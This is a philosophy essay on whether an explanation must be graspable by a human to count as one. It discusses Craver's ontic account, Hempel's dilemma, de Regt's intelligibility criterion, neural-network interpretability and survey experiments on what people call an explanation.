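# Whether an explanation must be graspable by some human to count as one

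## What counts as an explanation, and for whom

An explanation is, roughly, whatever answers the question of why something happened or why things are as they are. Modern debate goes back to 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature together with the particular circumstances. Much of the later debate has been about which relations in the world explain things, such as causes, laws or mechanisms. Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be something a person could understand. Some think a brain or a storm might have an explanation that no human could ever follow. Others hold that nothing counts as an explanation unless it can make somebody understand. Their disagreement is partly real and partly due to people using the word "explanation" for several different things.

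### The fault, the text and the telling

Suppose a car will not start because its owner left the interior light on overnight, which drained the battery and left the starter motor with too little current to turn the engine. A mechanic finds this out, writes it on the job sheet and telephones the owner to explain. "The explanation" could then mean the drained battery itself, the written description of the fault, or the mechanic's act of explaining it to the owner.

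Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, shows that a person and a cause explain in different senses. We can say that a lecturer explains to a class why a nerve cell fires, or that the flow of charged atoms across the cell's membrane explains the firing because it makes the cell fire, but "the lecturer and the flow explain the firing" sounds wrong. The same is true of the mechanic and the battery, because the mechanic tells someone why the car stopped, while the battery made it stop. Craver counts four uses of "explain" in all, including the mental act of applying an idea of the mechanism to the puzzle. Hochstein (2023), in *Dimensions of explanation*, treats that act as part of the communicative use, arguing that the point of telling people things is for them to understand.

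Telling can fail even when nothing else has gone wrong. The mechanic might tell the owner, clearly and convincingly, that the fuel pump has failed, and the owner would understand every word but be wrong about the car. Or the mechanic might give an accurate account in workshop jargon, or give it while the owner is thinking about something else. In those last two cases, the job sheet is fine. The battery cannot be mistaken or incomplete. Craver holds that only texts, tellings and thoughts can be, and that we judge them partly by how well they match the thing in the world.

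Hochstein accepts that people speak in these ways but denies that they have three separate concepts. On this view, every scientific explanation relates to the world, consists of some representation and addresses an audience, and these are dimensions for judging a single thing. For example, physicists find it hard to explain how boiling water changes from liquid to gas, because their models treat the pot as infinitely large. Pointing at a pot on a stove would not help them, although everything responsible for the boiling is in it. Hochstein seems right about what scientists want when they ask for an explanation, but the distinction is still worth keeping, because "there is an explanation that nobody can grasp" could mean that some causes are beyond anyone's power to trace, which is a modest claim, or that there could be an explanatory text that no one could read, which is a much stranger one.

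### Explanandum, explanans, understanding

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim took the explanandum to be a sentence describing the phenomenon and the explanans to be the sentences given to account for it. Later writers also use the words for facts and things, so a drained battery may itself be an explanans.

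The explanandum must be specified carefully, because different questions about the same behaviour or event can need different answers. Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, discusses vampire bats, which regurgitate blood after a night's hunting for companions that caught nothing. The answer to why bats share food concerns the evolution of cooperation, while the answer to why they regurgitate blood concerns their stomachs. Likewise, someone who asks why the car failed to start today when it started yesterday should hear that the light was left on overnight. Someone who asks why it failed when the neighbour's car started, even though that car's light was also on all night, may need to hear about the age of the battery.

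*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a workable definition of understanding: a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. The explanation must be accurate, so the owner who believes the fuel pump is broken has only the feeling of understanding. The person must also grasp the explanation, which takes more than being able to repeat it. One widely used test is whether they can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An owner who understands the fault knows that the car would have started had the light been off, that it will start from a charged battery, and that fresh petrol would not help.

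Intelligibility is the capacity of a representation, such as a text, diagram or model, to make someone understand what it explains, so it varies with the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the bending of starlight by the sun. The same explanation from the field equations of general relativity may enlighten a trained physicist and mean nothing to a layperson.

### Ontic, epistemic and pragmatic accounts

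On the ontic account, an explanation is the thing in the world responsible for the phenomenon being explained, whether or not anyone knows about it. Craver, who defends this account, accepts that some phenomena may be too complex for us ever to understand or model, but holds that they "have explanations nonetheless".

On the epistemic account, an explanation is a representation that gives, or could give, someone understanding or knowledge of why something is so. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, take this view of biology, where explaining something usually means describing a mechanism, a structure that does its job through its parts, what the parts do, and how they are organised. The mechanism is real and was at work long before anyone studied it, but explaining is done by people, using descriptions, diagrams and equations.

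On the pragmatic account, an explanation is an answer to someone's question, so the asker's interests and knowledge help decide what counts. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, bases the theory of explanation on a theory of why-questions. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, illustrate the asker's role with an example in which Bob asks Alice why she is so brown, and she replies that she has just been in Rome. Her answer is good if Bob can infer that she got a suntan there, but poor if he already knew about the trip or knows that it rained in Rome all week.

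The three are closer than these summaries make them look. Hempel and other opponents of the pragmatic account agreed that an explanation may enlighten one audience and baffle another. But they held that the notion of explanation has a core that can be stated without mentioning an audience, and defenders of the pragmatic account doubt this.

Suppose the owner abandons the car in a field and nobody ever looks under the bonnet. On the ontic account, the battery still explains why the car doesn't start. On the epistemic account, the battery is the cause but not itself an explanation, though somebody could produce one by describing it. On the pragmatic account, there is nothing to assess until someone asks a question. The choice between these accounts matters little here, because anyone who lifted the bonnet could have found the fault, but it matters more in cases where it is doubtful that anyone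 could find the cause.

### Who has to be able to grasp it

"Could give someone understanding" doesn't specify who must understand or what help they may have. Hochstein encounters this problem with a computer model of a brain circuit. Kindergarten children would get nothing from the model, but no one considers that a flaw in it. Hochstein answers that the relevant audience for a scientific explanation is working scientists. But working scientists have computers, libraries and colleagues, and they can pass a problem on to their successors, so we still have to decide how much of this help to allow. People use "graspable by some human" in at least five senses.

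In the most demanding sense, an explanation is graspable only if someone has already grasped it. Craver mentions gastric ulcers, which doctors once put down to emotional stress, though a bacterium causes them. Before anyone discovered the bacterium, "people can grasp why ulcers occur" was false if it meant that someone had already done so. It was true if it meant that some living human could, given ordinary teaching and a reasonable amount of time, because infection is not a very difficult idea. The drained battery is graspable in this undemanding sense too, even in the abandoned car.

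Suppose the car has a new battery but still fails to start about one morning in fifty. The cause is the timing of messages among several dozen small computers that control the locks, the fuel and the ignition, and the record of a single failed start runs to millions of lines. No engineer could take that in unaided, but one with notes, search tools and unlimited time could trace it from beginning to end. So "a human can grasp why this car will not start" is false if the human has only an ordinary memory and an ordinary working week, and arguably true if the human may have any aids and any amount of time. It is only arguably true because tracing the failure may not amount to grasping it. The engineer might be able to vouch for every line and still be unable to say, without running the whole thing again, what would have happened if one message had arrived a little earlier.

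The manufacturer might instead divide the work among specialists. One programmer understands the locks, another understands the ignition, and a chemist knows why the voltage drops in the cold. Together they find and fix the fault, although none of them could give the full explanation. If a firm can grasp an explanation, this firm has grasped one that no person in it has.

The remaining reading is that only a different kind of mind could grasp the explanation. Notes, colleagues and extra centuries would not help, because the explanation uses concepts that humans cannot form. As far as anyone knows, no car fault is like this, since people designed the parts and have words for them. The philosopher Colin McGinn has made a claim of this kind about consciousness. Such a claim needs its own evidence, because failing to find a fault, or being unable to hold all of it in mind at once, is a poor reason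 to think that humans cannot form the concepts needed to explain it.

### Neural networks and their overseers

Nobody designed the inner workings of a modern AI system the way engineers design a car. Most such systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn one set of numbers into another through a very long series of simple calculations. Each unit in the network (called a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain) takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights and other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. They are set by training, not by hand. An automatic procedure runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the examples are mostly text. According to SBS's *City-Sized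 Minds* (2026), the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in 14-point type, would cover about 46 square miles, enough to cover San Francisco.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a neural network is an odd object to study. Researchers can read every parameter exactly, repeat any run perfectly and change any number inside the network to see what follows. They are like a biologist who knows every chemical reaction in every cell of a body. Yet they still mostly do not know how the network does what it does. Interpretability research tries to find out, and its mechanistic branch looks for the parts of a network that matter to some behaviour and how those parts interact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's own. Matching outputs are not enough, because two different procedures can produce the same answers.

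Such accounts need concepts, meaning the distinctions a network draws and uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose value is large when the network is reading the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. If a researcher alters that value, the output shifts towards or away from blue things. There is a word for what this neuron tracks, but the survey's definition of a concept does not require one. A concept that a network uses and no human currently holds is a machine-only concept. It is also an alien concept only if people could not learn it even with good teaching. How common either kind is remains unclear. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because their methods mostly search for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability depends on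 the conjecture that humans can understand what networks learn when they learn something general.

This matters to the people who oversee AI systems, checking what a system does and deciding whether to allow, correct or stop it. If a network reaches its decisions using concepts that no human holds, an account of those decisions could be correct in every step and still be unreadable to the person who has to act on it. Rewriting it in familiar terms might make it readable but wrong. Another option is to teach the person the missing concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests checking whether the teaching has worked by testing how well the person predicts what the machine's concept will give on new examples. An account that a team of specialists could work through in ten years is graspable by humans, but it is of little use to someone who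 has to decide this week whether a system may keep running.

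## A brain simulation too complex for anyone to follow

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. No such simulation appeared in that time. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, was also working towards a simulation when Medical Xpress (2014) reported warnings about it. The researchers Kathinka Evers and Yadin Dudai thought that scientists still knew too little about the brain. It was also unclear whether anyone would understand the simulation once it existed.

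Philosophers had already built an argument on that last worry. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver imagined a simulation of the human nervous system so complex that no human could make sense of it. J. D. Trout, in *The psychology of scientific explanation* (2007), used a passage about how a new species forms. Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues report both examples in *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*. Craver and Trout both reason that the simulation or passage is an explanation but gives no human any understanding, so an explanation need not give anyone understanding. They were arguing against the idea that explanations consist of psychological events such as flashes of insight. If their reasoning works, it also counts against any epistemic or pragmatic account that requires a human audience.

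The obstacle in these examples is size. Craver says in *When mechanistic models explain* that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings", because we cannot store so much detail or keep track of so many interactions at once. He does not suggest that we would lack the concepts to understand it.

Suppose a woman is holding a cup of tea when a car backfires outside. Her arm jerks and she spills the tea. A laboratory has a simulation of her nervous system that models every cell correctly. *Simulation in computational neuroscience* adopts a definition on which a simulation is a series of states, in time order, that represents another series of states. When the laboratory feeds in the sound of the bang, the program goes through the same states her nerves did, and the simulated arm jerks. The record of that half-second is longer than anyone could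 read in a lifetime. Does that record explain why she spilled the tea?

Perhaps a large team could follow the record together, as the car manufacturer's specialists did with their fault, without any one member understanding much. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, expects neuroscience to go on like this, with collective knowledge growing enormously and no individual understanding much more than before. To rule out this possibility, suppose that no human or team could follow how the record gets from the bang to the jerk, whatever their tools and however long they had.

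Braverman and colleagues compare explanations to solvents. A liquid can be a solvent of salt even if it never meets any salt, but not if its nature prevents it from ever dissolving salt. An explanation that nobody has read is like the first liquid. If only human readers count, the simulation is like the second, because no human could follow it. Someone who thinks of explanation this way will deny that the simulation explains anything, and the thought experiment alone does not rebut that. Experimenters have since asked scientists and laypeople what they would say about the case, but Craver's side also has arguments that do not rely on anyone's intuition about it.

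### Hempel's dilemma

In 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim gave the classic reason for leaving understanding out of a theory of explanation, which philosophers now usually present as a dilemma. If "understanding" means a feeling, such as a sense of familiarity or of empathy with someone whose actions we want to explain, it is irrelevant, because a feeling does not affect whether an explanation is correct. If it means something intellectual, which for Hempel and Oppenheim was seeing the event as a case of some general law, it is redundant, because anyone who has a correct explanation already understands the event in this sense.

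An explanation doesn't seem to depend on a feeling of understanding. Braverman and colleagues mention two of Hempel's examples. Newton's law of gravitation was unfamiliar when it first appeared, yet it explained a great deal, and historians explain the actions of paranoid people with whom few readers can empathise. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, adds evidence from psychology. People are routinely overconfident, and once they know how something turned out, they tend to think they could have foreseen it. Trout argues that these two biases produce much of the feeling that an explanation is right, and that people often stop looking once they have that feeling. The ancient physician Galen presumably had it when he attributed melancholy to black bile. If a soothing narrator talked visitors through the laboratory's simulation and left them feeling that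 they understood the woman's arm, the simulation would explain no more than it did before.

The claim that intellectual understanding is redundant is much weaker, because the simulation shows that a laboratory can have a correct explanation of an event without understanding why it happened. The laboratory has the program on its computers and has checked it. By Hempel's standards the program is a correct explanation, since it derives the jerk of the arm from laws and starting conditions, even if nobody could follow the derivation. Craver credits the philosopher Ken Aizawa with the observation that Hempel's theory can allow for explanations too complex for us ever to know, provided that the test is whether it would be rational to expect the event, not whether anyone does expect it. Yet by hypothesis nobody in the laboratory understands why the arm jerked.

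Hempel could answer that having an explanation means taking it in, not just storing it on a disk. But then taking it in is a further achievement, which is neither a feeling nor part of the explanation. Hempel may not have objected to this. According to *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021), he seems to have held that whether someone understands an event through an explanation depends on that person's beliefs and cognitive abilities. He thought a theory of explanation could leave such understanding out.

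Wilkenfeld (2014), in *Functional explaining*, holds that explanations are whatever brings about understanding, under the right circumstances and in the right sort of way. He suggests that philosophers missed this idea for decades because they had no good theory of understanding, so defining explanation in terms of it seemed to reduce both to a feeling. They can now describe understanding as an ability, such as the ability to work out new consequences from a representation. That answers the worry about feelings, but it doesn't settle whether the simulation is an explanation, which depends on what the right circumstances are. The simulation is an explanation if they may include a reader with a memory a billion times larger than ours, but not if the reader has to be human.

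Michael Strevens, in *No Understanding without Explanation* (2013), connects the two notions in the opposite direction. He defines understanding as the grasp of a correct explanation, much as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. As Hempel wanted, explanation does not depend on an audience, but understanding is still an achievement, and someone can have the right text without it. This middle position handles the laboratory case well. The simulation may contain a correct explanation of the spilled tea, but nobody understands the spill because nobody grasps the explanation. However, it is hard to say what grasping is. Like the engineer who could vouch for every line of the car's record, the researchers don't grasp how the lines together lead to the jerk, and it is hard to describe what they lack without mentioning abilities of the kind Wilkenfeld has in mind.

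### What separates explanations from other true descriptions

Wesley Salmon did most to establish the ontic account, before Craver developed his version. Salmon pointed out that people say the moon's gravity explains the tides, or that a drop in temperature explains a burst pipe. Gravity and temperature are part of the physical world, so Salmon concluded that explanations "exist whether or not anyone ever discovers or describes them". On this account, the woman's nerves explain the jerk of her arm even if nobody can follow the simulation.

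Craver's 2014 defence rests partly on how people talk. He also thinks a theory of explanation has to distinguish explanations from the other things scientists produce, such as descriptions and predictions, and good explanations from bad ones. He argues that nobody can draw either distinction by studying only the form of a text or the mind of its reader.

Snell's law gives how far a beam of light will bend when it passes from air into glass. It is accurate and general, but it does not explain why the light bends. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse in a nerve cell, including surprisingly accurate formulas for how easily sodium and potassium cross the cell's membrane at each voltage. They said that they had not explained why the membrane behaves this way. Other scientists explained it later, when they discovered channels in the membrane that open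 and close with the voltage.

A fact can also help us predict something without explaining it. A brain scanner detects changes in the oxygen carried by the blood, and from these a researcher can infer which brain regions are active. But the activity causes the change in the blood, so the change doesn't explain the activity. A prediction can also rest on an irrelevant fact. Men who take birth control pills do not become pregnant, so it follows that a particular man who takes them will not become pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. There is nothing wrong with the logic in any of these cases, and a reader might find them all satisfying, but they fail as explanations because they do not identify the things in the world that are responsible for what they are meant to explain.

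The simulation meets two of Craver's standards, since it models the parts of the nervous system as well as its overall behaviour, and it follows causes and not just correlations. But Craver also requires an explanatory text to include all *and only* the relevant factors. The simulation includes the nerve cells that control the woman's digestion and those that store her memories of school, almost none of which had anything to do with the tea. By this standard, a complete simulation of the nervous system is a poor explanation of almost anything the nervous system does, and the reason has nothing to do with human memory.

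Someone could cut the irrelevant parts. In an earlier book, *Depth* (2008), Strevens describes how to do this by making a full account of the causes more and more abstract, for as long as what remains still ensures that the event happens. In the case of the tea, the result would be quite short. The startle reflex runs from the ear through a few groups of cells in the lower brainstem to the muscles, and a medical student can learn it in an afternoon. The thought experiment therefore needs a phenomenon whose relevant causes alone are too complex for us to grasp. Perhaps the woman's preference for tea over coffee is like that, if it depends a little on each of millions of connections that formed over forty years, but nobody knows whether it does. Craver cites work by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who found that even quite simple machines overwhelm people once they have more than a handful of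 parts, or once a flat drawing cannot show how the parts interact. But that finding is about individuals, and engineers understand machines with thousands of parts by using diagrams and notes and by working together.

Craver's examples also support only half of his claim. He holds that a representation conveys explanatory information "when and only when" it describes the thing in the world that is responsible. Each example is a text that doesn't pick out the responsible thing and doesn't explain, which supports "only when". None is a text that describes exactly the right things but that nobody can follow, which is the case in dispute. Someone who believes that explanations must give understanding can therefore accept everything Craver says about Snell's law, brain scanners and birth control pills, and still add understanding as a further requirement.

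The simulation is also an awkward example for the strict ontic account, because a simulation is a representation, and so at most an accurate report of an explanation. *Model and World* (Povich 2017), a dissertation that Craver supervised, has a version of the account that suits the example better. In this version, models themselves explain, if and only if they give approximately true information about the structures on which the phenomenon depends. The simulation does that, at least once somebody has removed the digestion from it, and the definition doesn't require anyone to be able to follow the model.

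### Wright and van Eck's objections

Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, argue that the ontic account fails and that some version of the epistemic account must be right. They begin with Salmon's examples from ordinary speech. People say that the moon explains the tides, much as they say that a key opens a door, although the key opens nothing until someone turns it. Similarly, they think, a cause explains nothing until someone cites it. If a dog's kidneys fail after it eats grapes, a vet may say that the grapes explain the illness, but nobody supposes that the grapes were explaining anything as the dog ate them. Wright and van Eck add that people also say an orbit "describes" a planet's motion. If ordinary speech proved that explanations exist out in the world, it would also prove, absurdly, that descriptions do.

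I think this is a good reply to Salmon. It is less effective against Craver's argument about good and bad explanations, which doesn't depend on people using the word "explain" for causes.

Wright and van Eck next object that defenders of the ontic account nearly always use particular causes as examples, such as the ice on the road that led to one accident, whereas scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event. A cardiologist, for example, explains heart disease in general rather than one patient's case. Wright and van Eck argue that kinds and generalisations do not cause anything, so an explanation cannot be both a concrete thing in the world and of scientific interest. Defenders of the ontic account have some room to answer. Craver says explicitly that the structures he has in mind may include laws, symmetries and statistical relations, and Wright and van Eck admit that someone could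 develop an ontic account around general causes, though they expect it to bring new problems.

Whatever the objection means for the ontic account, it shows that the simulation is limited because it models only one woman. It might bear on why *she* spilled the tea, but a scientist would be more likely to ask why people jump at loud noises. Simulating ten thousand nervous systems would produce ten thousand unreadable records of people jumping. Someone, or some program, would still have to find what the records had in common and ignore the rest.

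Their last objection is to a compromise from the philosopher Phyllis Illari, who suggested that the two sides stop arguing about what explanations are and ask what makes them good. One requirement would be faithfulness to the causes in the world. Wright and van Eck reply that this concedes the debate to the epistemic account. Only a representation can be faithful to anything, and that account has always said that explanations should represent the world accurately. I think they are right, since Craver himself applies such standards only to texts, tellings and thoughts, not to things like the drained battery.

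Even if all three objections succeed, and explanations are representations that aim at knowledge, that doesn't rule out the simulation, which is a very accurate representation. Wright and van Eck say that the relation between the epistemic account and understanding is unclear, and they warn against confusing the debates about the two. Someone could agree with them completely and still think that the simulation explains the spilled tea. To reject it as an explanation, we need a separate argument that explanations have to be intelligible to somebody.

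### Seeing consequences without calculating

The best-known argument of that kind comes from Henk de Regt. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), he and Dennis Dieks propose that a theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Their example is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed container makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. The theory is intelligible to anyone who can reason this way, even if they could not calculate the new pressure.

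De Regt and Dieks also imagine an oracle whose predictions always come true. They argue that scientists would not be satisfied with it, because nobody could see how it arrived at its predictions. De Regt also values intelligibility because explaining takes skill. A scientist has to choose which laws to apply to a messy situation and which details to ignore, which is hard to do with a theory they have no feel for. Intelligibility in this sense is very different from the feeling that worried Hempel, because we can check whether someone is able to say, without calculating, which way the pressure will go.

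The simulation does badly on this test, because nobody can say, without running it, what the arm would do if some group of cells fired a little late. But the theory that the programmers built into it may do quite well. Neuroscientists know roughly that if more of a nerve cell's sodium channels open, sodium flows in and the cell becomes more likely to fire. They have no similar intuition for how billions of cells behave together. De Regt and Dieks wrote their criterion for theories, and under it the theory here seems intelligible but the model built from it does not.

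Intelligibility in this sense also depends on the scientists. De Regt and Dieks accept that a theory that baffles one generation may be easy for the next to understand. On the ontic account, it would be absurd to say that the explanation of the spilled tea came into existence when a new group of students learned to understand it. It sounds less absurd to say that the students became able to explain the spill. De Regt needs only this weaker claim for his point about how science works, but it doesn't show that an unintelligible text cannot be an explanation.

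Some neuroscientists already face a milder version of this choice. Chirimuuta's *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* examines research that uses artificial neural networks to model the motor cortex and the visual system. It argues that the models that predict better give scientists less understanding of the brain. In a comment under The Brains Blog's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta says that she explicitly ties explanation to understanding, and leaves aside any theory that the best-qualified neuroscientists could not comprehend. This is more a decision about how to use the word "explanation" than an argument, though a sensible one for someone who wants to know what neuroscientists can hope to achieve.

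### What running the simulation adds

The simulation reproduces what the woman's nervous system did between the bang and the jerk. Does this explain why she jerked? In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver distinguishes explaining a behaviour from merely simulating it. A Tinkertoy machine can play noughts and crosses, but its gears don't explain how people play, because people don't have gears. The laboratory's simulation is different because it goes through the same steps as the woman's nervous system.

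But suppose someone built an exact duplicate of the woman. The duplicate would also spill her tea when the car backfired, and the same steps would lead to the spill. Nobody would call the duplicate an explanation of the original. So having the right mechanism is not enough to make one thing an explanation of another, and if the simulation explains more than the duplicate does, it must be because of what people can do with it.

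The researchers can stop the program, read off any value, silence a group of cells and run it again. Each run shows them what would have happened if things had been different. Craver thinks explanations are more useful than mere summaries because they let us answer many questions of this kind. Such answers also give people control, and a review of *Explaining the Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that most explanations in neuroscience are given partly to help control the brain. By these standards, the simulation would be the best explanatory model ever made, since researchers can use it to answer almost any question about the woman's nervous system.

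However, the researchers get these answers only by experimenting on the simulation. If they silence some cells and the arm stays still, they have learned one fact, but they have no idea what will happen with the neighbouring cells until they try those too. They would be in much the same position if they could rewind the woman and experiment on her, though the simulation is faster and hurts nobody. Looking up an answer in the machine wouldn't count in an exam, and whether the researchers "can answer" questions about the arm depends on whether it counts here.

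After enough runs, the people using the simulation might notice that only a few groups of cells matter, and that the signal passes between them in a certain order. Then they could say why the arm jerked and predict the result of the next run. But they would be doing so with a short description of the reflex, which they had found by running the simulation. Some researchers treat this kind of shortening as the mark of an explanation and try to measure it. The case is harder if they run the simulation for years and find that every cell matters a little and no shorter description will do. They would have learned something important about the nervous system, but I doubt they would have learned why it does what it does, although a mind that could consider all the cells at once might see a reason in what looked to them like only a list.

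### How much of the dispute is about a word

Craver and his opponents could agree on nearly everything about the spilled tea. Events in the woman's nerves made her arm jerk, the simulation describes those events correctly, and no human can learn from it why they led to the jerk. They would mainly be left to argue about whether "explanation" means the cause, the correct description or human understanding. The idea of an explanation that no human can grasp is coherent if the word means a cause, or a correct account that some larger mind could use, but not if explaining means getting a human to understand.

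Wright and van Eck deny that the debate is merely about words. They point out that defenders of the ontic account mean to overturn what most philosophers of science have believed about the nature of explanation, so it would be uncharitable to read them as suggesting a change of vocabulary. That fairly describes what the two sides intend. But when Craver says that scientists' need for usable diagrams and models comes "downstream" of the question of what explains what, and de Regt treats intelligibility as central, they seem to me to disagree mostly about what science is for. If the simulation were finished and correct, a government might have to decide whether to keep funding research into the startle reflex. The work would be done if science aims at an accurate record of the causes, but it may have hardly started if the aim is for people to understand why they jump at loud noises.

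## Experiments on what people are willing to call an explanation

Craver and Trout expected their readers to agree that a simulation or a text could be an explanation even if no human could follow it. Most philosophers of science seem to agree. In *Explanatory anti-psychologism overturned by lay and scientific case classifications*, Waskan, Harmon and colleagues (2014) recall a meeting of philosophers who study mechanisms, where someone asked for a show of hands on whether an incomprehensible simulation would have to give understanding to count as an explanation. Of about forty people, one raised a hand to say it would. But people who have spent years studying explanation may not use the word as everyone else does, and when experimenters put similar cases to the public and to scientists, the answers were much less one-sided.

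### Accounts that nobody could follow

Braverman and colleagues recruited 297 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read three short stories about scientists investigating how life began, how the brain produces experiences of colour, or what causes gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of radiation from distant galaxies. In one story, a little-known scientist, Dr Nikro, spends years on the chemistry of the brain, then posts calculations that show how certain brain cells produce experiences of colour. Hardly anyone visits the web page, but any specialist who studied it would understand how this happens, as Dr Nikro now does.

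Participants rated their agreement that the calculations constitute an explanation, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). They knew they could also say whether it was a good or satisfying explanation, so they didn't need to deny that it was an explanation just because they thought it was a poor one.

Other versions of the stories changed the account itself. In some, it described only how the thing might have happened, or described a possibility that later proved false. In others, it was too long for human memory and attention, though a person with augmented memory could follow it, or it involved properties that only a mind able to think in extra dimensions could grasp. In still others, nobody could follow the account because it was an enormously long text, a text about very exotic properties, or an enormously complex computer simulation.

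Braverman and colleagues removed 38 people who had taken part before, leaving 259, and then dropped any answer about a story the participant had misunderstood. That left 683 responses. They compared participants who had taken at least five college science courses with those who had taken fewer. They report only 631 responses across these groups and do not account for the other 52.

| What the story said about the account | Mean rating, five or more science courses | Mean rating, fewer than five |
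|---|---|---|
| Accurate, and scientists can understand it | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Possibly accurate, and scientists can understand it | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Possibly accurate at first, later shown to be false | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| Graspable only with augmented memory | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Graspable only by minds that think in extra dimensions | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Graspable by no one: text too long | −0.73 | −0.71 |
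| Graspable by no one: text too exotic | −1.10 | −0.86 |
| Graspable by no one: simulation too complex | −0.37 | −0.61 |

The ratings are all fairly close to neutral. Even Dr Nikro's accurate and readable calculations averaged less than one point out of three among people who had taken more science courses. Answers to every version varied widely, typically by almost two points either side of the mean. The simulation, the case closest to Craver's, averaged −0.37, so the group was divided and leaned slightly against calling it an explanation.

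Participants with fewer science courses rated all three kinds of ungraspable account significantly lower than the accurate one. Those with more courses rated only the exotic text significantly lower. They rated the simulation about 1.1 points below the accurate account, but Braverman and colleagues did not count this difference as significant (p = .028).

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the change in the story had no effect on people's answers. Researchers often call a result significant if p is below .05, a threshold that gives a false alarm in about one test in twenty when there is no effect. Braverman and colleagues ran eighteen tests, so they could expect roughly one false alarm even if none of their changes mattered. They therefore divided .05 by the number of tests and accepted only results with p below .0027.

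Two of the comparisons among people with more science courses had p = .004. One was between the accurate account and the text too long for anyone, and the other involved the minds that think in extra dimensions. In a single planned test, .004 would be quite strong evidence. Here it just misses a threshold that reduces false alarms but also causes some real differences to be missed. Braverman and colleagues call the result about extra dimensions suggestive. Neither result shows that people saw no difference.

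Braverman and colleagues think scientific training may make sheer size seem less of an obstacle, because scientists know many techniques for analysing and displaying complicated systems. Someone who has seen a supercomputer's output turned into a coloured map of a storm may doubt a story in which nobody could ever make sense of the simulation.

### Readers with better memories or stranger minds

The stories about enhanced or different minds bear most directly on whether an explanation needs a human reader. Braverman and colleagues compared them with the possibly accurate account that scientists could understand. Among people with fewer science courses, the mean fell significantly, from 1.31 to 0.35 when the reader needed augmented memory and to −0.24 when the reader had to think in extra dimensions. Among people with more courses, it fell from 0.97 to 0.29 (p = .16) and −0.36 (p = .004) respectively,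 but neither drop met the threshold for significance. Braverman and colleagues conclude that people with scientific training may be quite flexible about who has to be able to understand an explanation.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Needing augmented memory lowered the rating by about 0.7 points in the group with more science courses and about 1.0 in the other group. Needing to think in extra dimensions lowered it by about 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively. The two groups reacted in much the same way, but the group with more courses gave only about half as many answers, which made its drops harder to tell from chance. The differences between the groups' drops, 0.2 or 0.3 points, are about half their standard errors, so they are no real evidence that the groups differ.

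The same caution applies to truth. People with more science courses rated a false account about 0.7 points lower than an accurate one, a difference that was not significant either. If a non-significant fall showed that these people do not require explanations to have human readers, it would also show that they do not require explanations to be true. Braverman and colleagues are tentatively willing to accept this about truth, and compare the false accounts to Ptolemy's theory of the planets, which once seemed to make sense of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. But people with fewer science courses did rate false accounts significantly lower, and a larger sample of people with more courses might have done so too.

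In both groups, a text too long for any human scored about a point higher if someone with augmented memory could follow it than if nobody could. Braverman and colleagues do not report testing this difference, and the groups are small, with only 21 or 22 answers about the text that nobody could follow. Still, the pattern suggests that people are more willing to call something an explanation if someone could possibly follow it, even if no such reader exists yet. This fits neither the view that readers are irrelevant nor the view that only present-day humans count.

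In these stories, the enhanced reader is only hypothetical, and nobody has understood the account. Braverman and colleagues point out that participants may have rated the account lower for that reason, and not because its reader would have to be unusual.

### Understood now, later or never

Waskan and colleagues tested the effects of actual and possible understanding separately. They told participants about a scientist's model of gamma-ray bursts, in three versions. In the first, the scientist comes to understand the bursts by using the model. In the second, nobody understands them yet, but a competent scientist who studied the model could. In the third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone ever to understand the bursts through it. Participants were more willing to call the model an explanation when someone actually understood the bursts than in either of the other versions.

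A less direct experiment, described in Tania Lombrozo's review *Explanation* (2016), had people read an article in the style of popular science about a Dr Brown, whose paper and computer model reproduce the bursts. Readers then had to say whether the article had contained a sentence stating that the paper and model "provide an explanation for why type-B2 stars produce gamma-ray bursts". The article had no such sentence, but readers who thought of Dr Brown's work as an explanation were expected to misremember seeing it. Over 80 per cent did so when Dr Brown understood the bursts, compared with about half in each of the versions where nobody yet understood them or nobody ever would. Working scientists made fewer mistakes overall but showed the same pattern.

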